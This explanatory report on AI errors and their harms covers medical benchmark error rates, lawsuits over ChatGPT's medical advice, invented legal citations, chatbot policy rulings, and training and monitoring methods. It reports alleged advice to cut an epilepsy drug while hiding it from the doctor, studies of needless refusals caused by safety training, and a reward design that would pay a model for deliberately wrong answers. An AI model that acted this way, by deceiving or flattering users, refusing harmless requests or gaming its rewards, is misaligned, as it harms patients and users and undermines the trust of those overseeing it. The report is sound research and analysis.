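The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the answer left out something the patient needed. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates and did not differ significantly from one another. All the models did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice, a kind of robustness failure that Song and colleagues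 describe.

For comparison, a plan of doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Such a plan makes every possible omission and no other error, so these are also the cases with a step that all three raters considered critical. An omission could count as severe only in these cases, which makes the worst model's result look worse. If omissions accounted for 80% of its severe cases, it missed a critical step in about 20% of all cases, or more than half of those that had one.

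However, the grading is strict, and the language model that does it often marks an action as missing if the answer only implies it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect an adviser to spell out. The cases were also difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, so the rates don't apply to everyday questions about headaches.

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a proposal to have language models judge medical harm, cites the result as "up to 24.6%" and gives no lower figure. A hospital choosing a tool needs the whole range, because the worst system's error rate was more than eight times that of the best.

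### Lawsuits over medical advice

Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco in 2026 allege serious injuries after medical advice from ChatGPT. Both concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026.

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July. According to a Reuters story carried by ARY News, *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), Winters had recurrent dizzy spells, and his complaint alleges that ChatGPT recommended limiting his movement and staying at home. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it allegedly replied that this was probably not dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs usually caused by a blood clot. According to the complaint, doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused it.

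If this account is accurate, the model failed to connect two facts that together indicated a danger, one of which resulted from its own advice. According to the complaint, ChatGPT also initially told Winters to consult a professional but later stopped doing so. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care. He added that treating chatbots as the sole explanation for people's medical decisions "oversimplifies a much bigger challenge".

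The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October. Wan had epilepsy and took 400 mg of lamotrigine a day. According to the complaint, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), she worried that the drug was affecting her speech before job interviews. In January, GPT-4o allegedly gave her a plan to reduce the dose to zero over about 25 days and advised her not to tell her doctor. She died around 12 February. The medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her parents allege that stopping the drug contributed.

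Pusateri called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.

The complaint reports that Wan's lamotrigine level after death was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, against a laboratory range of 3 to 14. That supports the claim that she had cut her dose, but not the claim that the cut caused her death. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports that her medicine had become less effective around 2021 and that she began having seizures almost daily, so she was already at risk. The allegation that ChatGPT helped a patient stop an epilepsy drug without her doctor's knowledge seems more serious than the speed of the plan. The US label generally recommends reducing the dose over at least two weeks, and this plan took longer.

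Dupré also describes an earlier exchange, apparently about an antidepressant rather than lamotrigine. Wan asked whether she could cut her pills without telling the doctor. ChatGPT agreed and called this a common "self-initiated dosage adjustment". Several medical professionals told the *New York Times* they had never heard the term, so it was probably a hallucination. Like the four-hour rule for aspirin, the term made risky advice sound like established practice. The exchange is consistent with the allegation that ChatGPT went along with hiding a dose change from a doctor, but it doesn't confirm the lamotrigine plan.

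The plaintiffs in both suits argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) and Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. ARY News also mentions a May suit in which parents allege that ChatGPT coached their son to take a dangerous combination of substances before he died of an accidental overdose. OpenAI called that situation heartbreaking too and said it was continuously working on safety.

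These complaints describe long conversations, whereas in NOHARM a doctor sends one message and gets one answer. Wan was sending more than 1,500 messages a week by 2025, and Winters talked to ChatGPT about his diagnoses for months. A single-message test can't show whether a model's warnings fade over a conversation of that length. Lawsuits typically reach court months after the events, so they can't show how current models behave.

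### Invented citations in court

The evidence from law is firmer, because anyone with access to court records can check whether a case exists. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, traces the problem from that case and notes that most later instances involve people representing themselves.

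Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database covers dozens of countries, but it is most complete for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

The number of cases Charlotin logged fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 in the fourth by the time of the article, a pace that would give about 200 for the quarter, though late additions could raise the figure. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and doesn't consider the total large, "all things considered".

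Less obvious errors may be replacing some of the invented cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations in a brief but left the false statements of law in place. A program that checks only for invented cases and quotations would not flag the revised brief.

A lawyer's mistake can harm the client. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute found that a California attorney had relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings in three filings. The judge ordered payment of up to $10,000 towards the other side's legal costs and barred the attorney from representing the plaintiffs, who therefore lost their lawyer partway through the case.

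Specialised research tools make errors too, even though they search real case law before answering. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues put their hallucination rates at 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Those figures are now dated, and a lawyer can't use them to judge how reliable the products on sale in late 2026 are.

Court decisions can also spread the invented cases, because a judge who discusses a fake citation puts the case's name into legal databases. UNC Law Library reports that the research service Lexis is introducing a notice on such decisions that warns of "unverifiable citations that may be invalid". Without a warning, a hurried researcher might take the judge's mention of the case as evidence that it exists.

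### When a company's chatbot invents a policy

Customers have little reason to check a company chatbot's answers about the company's policies. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It answered that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the airline had no such policy and refused his claim.

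Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. The ruling is stronger evidence than a complaint because the tribunal heard both sides and found that the false statement had cost a customer money. It is weaker as legal authority because the tribunal deals with small disputes and other courts don't have to follow its decisions.

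The Munich ruling against Google in May 2026 similarly treated an AI summary as the company's own statement. That case concerned the reputation of two publishers, not a promise to a customer, and the ruling is not final. Companies would still take a risk by assuming that a court will blame the software. Both decisions also leave room for argument about whether a company is liable when its chatbot tells users to check its answers or when a customer has good reason to doubt them.

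The three fields differ in who is responsible for checking a model's output. Courts expect lawyers to verify every citation, whatever tool they used. In customer service, the *Moffatt* decision held the company responsible for what its chatbot said. In medicine, OpenAI says that ChatGPT is no substitute for a professional, while the plaintiffs want OpenAI held responsible for the advice.

### How well people check

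Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial of what doctors do with AI advice. The 101 physicians each wrote treatment plans for six NOHARM cases. They had conventional references for two cases, access to GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for the other two.

The score combined how much of the needed care a plan covered with how much of what it recommended was appropriate. Severe items counted 24 times as much as mild ones, and moderate items 8 times as much. Suppose a case calls for one severe item, two moderate items and four mild ones, for a total weight of 24 + 16 + 4 = 44. A plan that omits only the severe item covers six of the seven items but only 20/44, or 45%, of the needed care by weight.

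Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still below the leading models working alone. This was partly because they left many appropriate actions from their chats with GPT-5.4 out of their plans. Including all of the model's suggestions would have raised their scores above those of the model's own answers. Many physicians hardly used the model, and those who did averaged 1.8 exchanges per case.

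In this trial, ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than one might expect from warnings about blind trust in AI. But GPT-5.4 was the strongest model on this test at the time under a similar prompt, so its advice was usually worth taking. The trial did not vary the length, fluency or confidence of the answers, or measure how often physicians caught a planted error. Researchers could measure the effect of confidence by giving two groups the same advice, errors included, with hedged wording for one group and unhedged wording for the other, and counting the errors each group accepted.

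Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch, because an incomplete answer can look complete. Suppose a doctor catches 90% of wrong recommendations but only 20% of omissions (both figures are invented). If 80 of every 100 severe errors are omissions, the doctor will miss 64 omissions and 2 wrong recommendations. The human reviewers in the privacy benchmark described earlier also had trouble catching omissions.

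Outside experiments, one reason people skip checks is that they mistakenly believe the software has already done them. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who thought an AI tool was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. The tool wasn't connected, and eight filings cited nonexistent authorities.

Service workers neglected to check AI content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors, according to a March 2026 paper cited in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). Axios adds that checking can use up the time the tool was meant to save. Even a warning may not be enough to prevent repeated errors. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama attorney who promised not to repeat the mistake after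 learning that a filing contained a made-up precedent. The state's supreme court later sanctioned the attorney over briefs with numerous nonexistent cases.

### Why counts and test scores don't give an injury rate

The total in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* can't show how often AI invents a citation, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. The 376 cases from the third quarter would be about 0.4% of 100,000 such filings, but about 0.004% of 10 million. The total also omits invented citations that nobody noticed, because *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material.

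Counts can also be too high. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court did not determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) found the case among 48 supposedly documented incidents in a tracker of AI failures. Lawyers made citation errors before chatbots existed, so a false citation alone doesn't prove AI was involved.

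Scientific papers allow a better estimate, because researchers can count both the total references and the fake ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 were hallucinated. In biomedicine, Fortune (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had at least one fake reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. These rates don't measure how many patients received worse treatment because of false references.

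Test scores have the opposite problem, because they give a rate of errors but don't count injuries. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. Multiplying that number by NOHARM's lowest rate of severe errors, 2.9%, would not give a meaningful estimate of injuries, because most people don't ask the kind of question that a doctor sends to a specialist, and many don't follow the answer or rely on it alone. Wu and colleagues also warn against reading their rates as real-world event rates.

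The small number of lawsuits doesn't show that injuries are rare. Someone harmed by bad advice may never realize the advice was the cause, and few people would go to court over a lost airline discount. Even a low rate of serious harm could affect many people. If one in a million of those daily users were seriously harmed, that would be 40 people a day, or about 14,600 a year.

To estimate the real rate of harm, researchers would need a representative sample of conversations linked to what happened to the users afterwards. The study of donated ChatGPT conversations included thousands of exchanges but no medical outcomes. Outcomes are available from the lawsuits, but only for a few, unrepresentative users. Researchers would also need a comparison group, since some people who ask a chatbot about a symptom would have become seriously ill whatever it told them.

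## Training methods that reduce these failures

Developers can reduce a model's errors without knowing how many people those errors injure. During training, they choose which answers to reward and which examples the model learns from. Researchers have used both to target the failures described so far, usually with some success and some side effects. For example, a model may give fewer correct answers or start refusing harmless requests.

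### Rewarding "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers usually gives an abstention no more reward than an invented answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This matches the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with the confidence threshold set at 50%.

The training method compares several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a model abstains twice and answers wrongly twice. If abstentions and wrong answers both score −1, all four attempts score the same and the model learns nothing from them. With the three-way reward, abstentions score 0 and the average is −0.5, so abstaining becomes more likely. If the model instead gives two right answers and one wrong answer and abstains once, the average is 0.25,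 so abstaining becomes less likely. The reward therefore encourages abstention on questions that the model gets wrong more often than right.

The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the context. The abstention figures are calculated by subtracting the right and wrong answers from the total.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
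| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The three-way reward led to about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the right-or-wrong reward. Most people would accept that tradeoff for medical advice. But 30% of the answers the model still gave were wrong, which is too many for a user to rely on them. To get answers only above 90% confidence, a developer would have to raise the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 9, and the model would then probably give even fewer right answers.

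The loss of accuracy was larger on harder questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require joining several facts, the share of right answers was 26.1% with the right-or-wrong reward and 15.0% with the three-way reward. Without retrieved documents, both models in the main comparison gave slightly fewer right answers after training than before.

An older approach is to find the questions a model can't answer and fine-tune it to abstain on them. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, changed the target answer to "I don't know". After this training, Qwen2.5-7B without documents gave about as few wrong answers as with the three-way reward, but only about half as many right ones. Llama with documents still answered 48.8% of questions wrongly.

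Factual questions like these have short answers, but a reply about warfarin might contain ten statements, and a single reward for the whole reply doesn't show which one was invented. A developer could reward the share of statements that a reliable source supports, but a model could then raise its score by writing less. Ten statements with one error would score 90%, while one safe sentence would score 100% and might omit the warning the user needed. When a model is trained on long answers, the reward therefore has to count missing content as well, especially in medicine, where omissions accounted for most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study.

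Agents need to abstain when they lack the right tool. Yin and colleagues tried to teach this to the version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to reason before acting. They used preference training on pairs of responses. When the tool was missing, the preferred response was to admit that. They also included requests where the tool was available and the preferred response was to use it, so that the model wouldn't learn to decline everything.

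The extra training reduced the failure rate from 90.2% to 55.8% when the model had no tools and from 100% to 71.4% when it had an irrelevant one. The model still failed more often than it had before it learned to reason. Its score on ordinary tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34, losing about half of the improvement that came from learning to reason.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Abstention is all or nothing, but a user may prefer an uncertain answer with an honest warning. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence after each answer and rewarded it for both correctness and calibration:

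reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. At 90% confidence, the reward is 1 − (0.9 − 1)² = 0.99 for a right answer and 0 − 0.9² = −0.81 for a wrong one. At 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25. Lowering the stated confidence from 90% to 50% therefore reduces the reward by 0.24 if the answer is right and increases it by 0.56 if it is wrong.

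If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. It then earns p² on average, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70% and 0.45 if it states 90%.

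*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic calibration penalty, which has no upper limit, could reward a model for giving wrong answers on purpose. A model that is 50% sure of its best answer would average about −0.19 if it gave that answer and stated its confidence honestly, but would earn 0 if it gave an answer it knew was wrong and stated 0% confidence. With the squared penalty, the honest answer averages 0.25 and the deliberate error still earns 0.

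Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so uncertainty was often justified. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six sets of questions it hadn't trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

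| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37. These figures are consistent with the model stating 100% confidence nearly every time. The calibration reward almost eliminated the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

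On unfamiliar subjects, the calibration reward still helped, but stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average. A right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stated confidence is therefore somewhat useful for deciding which answers to check, but it isn't reliable enough for software to accept a drug recommendation just because the model reports 90% confidence.

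Training on mathematics gave a similar result. Calibration error on mathematics was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the right-or-wrong reward. The researchers also tried first fine-tuning the model on 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 analysed how certain an answer was. This produced the best calibration but considerably reduced accuracy on other subjects, possibly because the model lost some of what it had learned earlier.

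The calibration reward does not encourage a model to abstain, because a guess with accurately stated confidence never earns a negative reward on average. Someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough to act on.

### Training the chain of thought

A model trained only on final answers gets no direct signal about which step went wrong. If a model calculating a drug dose converts 44 pounds to 44 kg in its chain of thought and then multiplies correctly, a low reward for the final answer discourages the correct multiplication along with the mistake. Feedback on individual steps would mark only the conversion as wrong, but a person or an automated checker has to check every step.

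Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Matters*, took an intermediate approach and trained on the quality of the whole chain. They worked with models that reason about images, which sometimes describe objects that aren't there. The usual preference training compares complete responses, and the probability of a response has two parts:

P(chain and answer) = P(chain) × P(answer, given the chain)

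Preference training can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected responses mostly by changing the answer rather than the reasoning chain. Kong and colleagues found evidence of this when they gave both responses in each pair the same chain, so only the answers differed. A model trained on these pairs invented objects about as often as one trained on the complete pairs.

After the usual training, invented objects were also more common in chains than in answers, and answers contained none when the chain contained none. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that errors spread from the chain to the answer. A longer text has more chances to mention an object that isn't in the picture, and a confusing picture could cause errors in both the chain and the answer.

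The method adds training pairs that have the same answer but different reasoning chains, one good and one damaged. Training makes the answer more probable after the good chain than after the damaged one. To find good chains, the researchers had the model explore many lines of reasoning and used a second model to score them. To make damaged chains, they deleted the 20% of tokens most closely tied to the image.

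The study tested four models, each with about 7 billion weights, on descriptions of 300 photographs. Before training, 31% to 37% of the descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't there, depending on the model. After training, 19% to 24% did. With the usual preference training, the range was 27% to 40%, and one model got worse.

The gains may not carry over to reasoning about text. A chain with missing words is easier to recognise as bad than a fluent one with a wrong unit, such as the "44 kg" chain. Kong and colleagues suggest that later work score individual steps and include subtler errors in logic.

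### Fifty examples of safe reasoning

A small amount of training data greatly reduced unsafe answers from models whose reasoning identifies a danger and then justifies ignoring it. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests to the 1,000 science and puzzle problems used to train s1.1-7B, then repeated the training from the start. The rate of unsafe answers on their main test fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of accuracy in mathematics or science. The same method cut the rate from 81.7% to 8.1% for a Llama model.

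After retraining, about 37% of the model's safe responses still contained an excuse for complying in the chain of thought, but the model refused anyway. Its internal compliance signal was weaker, which suggests that the training reduced its tendency to comply but did little to correct its reasoning. It still gave unsafe answers about a fifth of the time on prompts written to defeat safety training.

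All of these test requests were harmful, so the results can't show whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of request when they compared ways to write safety examples. They fine-tuned four reasoning models, with 7 billion to 32 billion weights, on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests and 100 responses to harmless ones. They then measured unsafe answers to 50 plainly worded harmful questions and needless refusals of 150 harmless questions with alarming wording. The table averages the results over the four models.

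| Reasoning in the safety examples | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals | Mathematics and coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 36.5% | 2.0% | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1's usual reasoning | 10.5% | 1.9% | 64.0 |
| R1's reasoning, with improved instructions | 1.0% | 7.5% | 62.7 |
| Short reasoning | 3.5% | 6.9% | 63.7 |
| Fixed checklist of harms | 5.0% | 9.4% | 64.1 |
| Refusal with no reasoning | 30.0% | 4.8% | 56.0 |

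Examples with some reasoning worked much better than bare refusals, but the reasoning didn't have to be long. The improved, short and checklist versions differed by only one or two of the 50 questions per model, which is too few to show which is best.

R1's usual reasoning did less well partly because many examples rejected the harmful core of a request but wavered over the harmless-looking details around it. A safety filter missed this pattern and removed other bad examples instead, so the pattern's share of the examples rose from 33% to 66%. Removing the wavering examples too cut one model's rate of unsafe answers from 45% to 21% in a separate test. Removing every example with a risky pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data, so the researchers changed R1's instructions to produce better examples.

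### Reasoning about consequences

Models that refuse harmless requests because of alarming words need a different kind of training example. Wu and colleagues, who built CB-Bench, also produced CS-Chain-4k, a training set of 4,000 requests, many of which sound dangerous but are harmless. The responses reason about what would happen if the model complied. Another language model wrote five responses to each request, and the researchers discarded requests with no safe response and kept one response for each of the rest.

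They fine-tuned two models on this set. For comparison, they fine-tuned some copies on ordinary safety reasoning about the same requests, and others on that ordinary data with the reasoning removed.

| Model and training | Answered harmful requests that sounded harmless | Refused harmless requests that sounded alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 60.6% | 26.0% |
| Answers only | 14.8% | 68.8% |
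| Ordinary safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% |
| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 70.1% | 17.3% |
| Answers only | 8.7% | 74.2% |
| Ordinary safety reasoning | 24.6% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning about consequences | 20.0% | 51.3% |

Reasoning about consequences did slightly better than ordinary safety reasoning on both measures. But it doubled needless refusals in one model and tripled them in the other, so the data did not stop the models from relying on alarming words. On XSTest, another set of harmless questions with such words, the Qwen model answered 70.6% after training, up from 65.6%, and the Mistral model answered 67.9%, down from 70.7%. General knowledge scores barely changed.

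Whether this training is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a Qwen-based assistant gets 10,000 requests like those in the table, of which 100 are harmful but sound harmless and the other 9,900 are harmless but sound alarming. The training would prevent about 44 unsafe answers and add about 2,700 needless refusals, or roughly 61 for each unsafe answer prevented.

### Listing harms before answering

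*InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained models to list possible harms before answering, explain their consequences and set rules for avoiding them. If a user on warfarin asks about a headache, the model might list bleeding as a possible harm and set a rule against recommending aspirin or ibuprofen.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the lists for about 30,000 training examples, with an average of 2.4 harms each. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward based on a moderation program's rating of the final answer. Producing the data took 7.8 days and the training took 72 GPU-hours, which is little compute for a model of this size.

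The models' answers to 2,652 unethical requests about medicine, law and finance were rated for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Qwen3-8B scored 3.12 before training and 1.22 after both stages. It scored 1.62 when it was fine-tuned on the original answers, without lists of harms, and then trained with reinforcement learning. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 61% to 63% after training, though this result came from a single run.

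A more careful comparison casts doubt on whether listing harms in training examples helps. Kim and colleagues rewrote 23,063 such examples to list positive goals instead, then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each version. Listing goals did at least as well, with an average harmfulness of 1.01 compared with 1.23 for listing harms. However, both copies refused 98% of harmless questions with alarming wording. A model that refuses nearly everything will look safe on a test of harmful requests, so this comparison can't show whether listing harms would help a model that still answers harmless questions.

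The full training was less extreme. After both stages, Qwen3-8B refused 36.1% of the harmless questions and 92.7% of the requests it should have refused. When the reward included a penalty for needless refusals, the rates were 32.0% and 92.0%.

The reward is also poorly suited to the aspirin case. A moderation program looks for content such as violence or hate, so it would probably give "take two aspirin" a good rating. The model could list bleeding as a risk and still recommend aspirin without reducing its reward.

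### Larger models and ordinary requests

There is little evidence on how this training affects larger models. Kim and colleagues' main training results are for models with 7 billion or 8 billion weights. They also tested InvThink on models from 270 million to 72 billion weights, and it had the highest safety score at nearly every size, but in that experiment they only told the models to list harms and did not train them to do so.

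Zhang and colleagues trained two models of different sizes from the same family, and the rate of needless refusals didn't change consistently with size. With short reasoning examples, the rate was 12.0% for the 7-billion-weight model and 2.7% for the 32-billion-weight one. With the improved R1 examples, the rates were 6.7% and 7.3%. A developer could not safely use these results to predict the rate for a much larger commercial model.

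Ordinary requests are another gap. Most of the safety examples teach a model when to refuse, but someone on warfarin who asks about a headache needs an answer that includes a warning. Researchers could test the trained models better by asking them everyday questions like those in SAGE-Eval and counting how often they give the warning, refuse, or warn when there is no danger.

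## Checks applied while a model answers

A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't retrain the model, but it can add checks around it. Some checks change the context before the model answers, some monitor the chain of thought, and others examine the finished answer.

### Asking the user for missing facts

The dog owner who asked about prednisone left out the dog's weight, which the assistant could get with one question. Other gaps are less obvious. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues discuss a test question about the size of a criminal jury. Several numbers count as correct, including 6, 7, 12 and 15, because jury sizes vary by jurisdiction. A model that replies "12" has assumed a jurisdiction without saying so.

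Whether the model should ask a question depends on the stakes. If there is a 5% chance that its assumption is wrong, asking is worthwhile when acting on the wrong assumption would be more than 20 times as bad as the delay from asking. That is clearly true of the dog's medicine. For the jury question, the model would probably serve the user better by giving the number for several places.

A model has to detect that a question lacks information before it can ask the user for it. Even after Gu and colleagues trained a model on such questions, it failed to detect the missing information in about 22% of them. Laban and colleagues found that a model that has already guessed may not fully recover when it receives the missing facts. An application could therefore collect the user's answers before sending the model one complete request.

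### Removing details the task doesn't need

An assistant can't reveal a detail it never received. For the manager's newsletter request, the software could give the model team events from the calendar but withhold personal appointments. Removing even one detail can help a lot. Without the writer's age range, the anonymous post described earlier would fit about 20 people instead of one.

Simple filters remove too little, as Staab and colleagues found with Reddit comments. Fine-tuned models look more promising, but the evidence so far comes mainly from artificial messages.

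A filter can also remove too much. One that withholds all health information would protect the pregnant employee but also hide the warfarin from an assistant about to recommend a painkiller. The software therefore needs a rule for each kind of task, and someone has to decide what the task requires before seeing the answer.

### Looking things up

Retrieval gives the model sources, and it prevents invented references much better than it prevents misreadings of real ones. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on difficult questions about law, research, medicine and programming. Each conversation had two follow-up questions, and the models had to cite sources for their claims. A separate checking system then looked for each source and compared it with the claim. These are the failure rates for the research questions.

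| Model | Reference missing or wrong | Content not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

One claim cited a real paper as evidence that the SimpleQA test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper stresses that the test's answers should not change over time. A user who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the error. The models often lacked the text they were citing because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

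Averaged over all four subjects, search cut Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%. But with search, GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus 4.5's rate on programming questions rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Newer models have replaced both, and the questions were designed to be hard, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use in late 2026.

Models also invent answers to questions that the documents they are given don't answer. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 17 of 35 models did this for more than a quarter of these questions, even with the shortest context tested, 32,000 tokens. The best model did so for 1.2%. For most models the rate rose with context length, which is a reason to retrieve a few relevant passages instead of everything that might help.

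### Right sources, wrong conclusion

When a question needs several sources, the model also has to join them correctly. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, and his wife was Helen Pitts Douglass. An agent might mistake William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, for its publisher and spend its remaining searches on Nell's marriage. Its answer would then be wrong even if every page it found was accurate. *SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval by agents, warns that repeated searching can reinforce such errors, because an invented claim from one step becomes part of the next query.

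Wei and colleagues used a checklist to try to keep a model from answering before it has found the necessary evidence. The model lists the sub-questions it has to answer, searches for one at a time, records the supporting passages and answers only when it has resolved them all. They tested this with GPT-4o-mini, an older model, on 1,000 questions that require joining several facts. With one of the two search systems, the number of wrong answers given without a necessary passage fell from 383 to 274, but the total number of wrong answers fell only from 577 to 572. With the other system, the total fell more, but still by much less than the number of wrong answers given without a necessary passage.

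With the checklist, the model found more of the evidence, but it often closed a sub-question too early or gave up. Part of the shift towards reasoning errors also comes from how Wei and colleagues labelled mistakes. They counted closing a sub-question too early as a reasoning error when the model used the checklist, but usually as missing evidence when it didn't.

A model can have all the evidence, read it correctly and still give the wrong answer. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. The model correctly found that Norman Jewison, who directed *Moonstruck*, was born in 1926 and that Nicole Holofcener, who directed *Please Give*, was born in 1960. It also correctly concluded that Jewison was born first, but then answered "*Please Give*".

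### Monitoring the steps

A monitor can look for errors while the model is still reasoning. Wang and colleagues, who drew up the list of nine error types, built one using a second language model that runs alongside the first. Each time the first model finishes a step, the monitor receives the question and all the steps so far. It returns a verdict on the newest step, an error type, a confidence score, a quotation of the faulty passage and a short explanation. If the monitor reports an error with confidence above a chosen threshold, the software stops the first model before the error can affect later steps.

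The researchers tested the monitor on 450 chains of thought and measured how often it picked out the first faulty step.

| Checker | Found the first faulty step |
|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, a hallucination detector | 44.36% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model that scores steps | 68.83% |
| Monitor using GPT-4o | 73.11% |
| Monitor using gpt-oss-20b | 82.66% |
| Monitor using Gemini 3 Flash | 84.00% |
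| Monitor using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 84.88% |

When the best monitor found the right step, it also named the right type of error 85.37% of the time, so it got both right in about 72% of chains. The comparison with SelfCheckGPT is somewhat unfair, since SelfCheckGPT looks for factual claims that change between samples and can miss bad logic that a model repeats in every sample.

The test set is the bigger problem, because only one of its five sources contained naturally occurring errors. The researchers induced the errors in the other four. The paper describes drawing 50 chains from each source, which would total only 250, so the exact mix of the 450 chains is unclear.

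The accuracy figures also cover only chains that contain an error, and Wang and colleagues leave the study of false alarms on correct chains to future work. False alarms could matter a great deal because the monitor checks every step. If it wrongly flagged 1% of correct steps, it would interrupt about 40% of correct 50-step chains.

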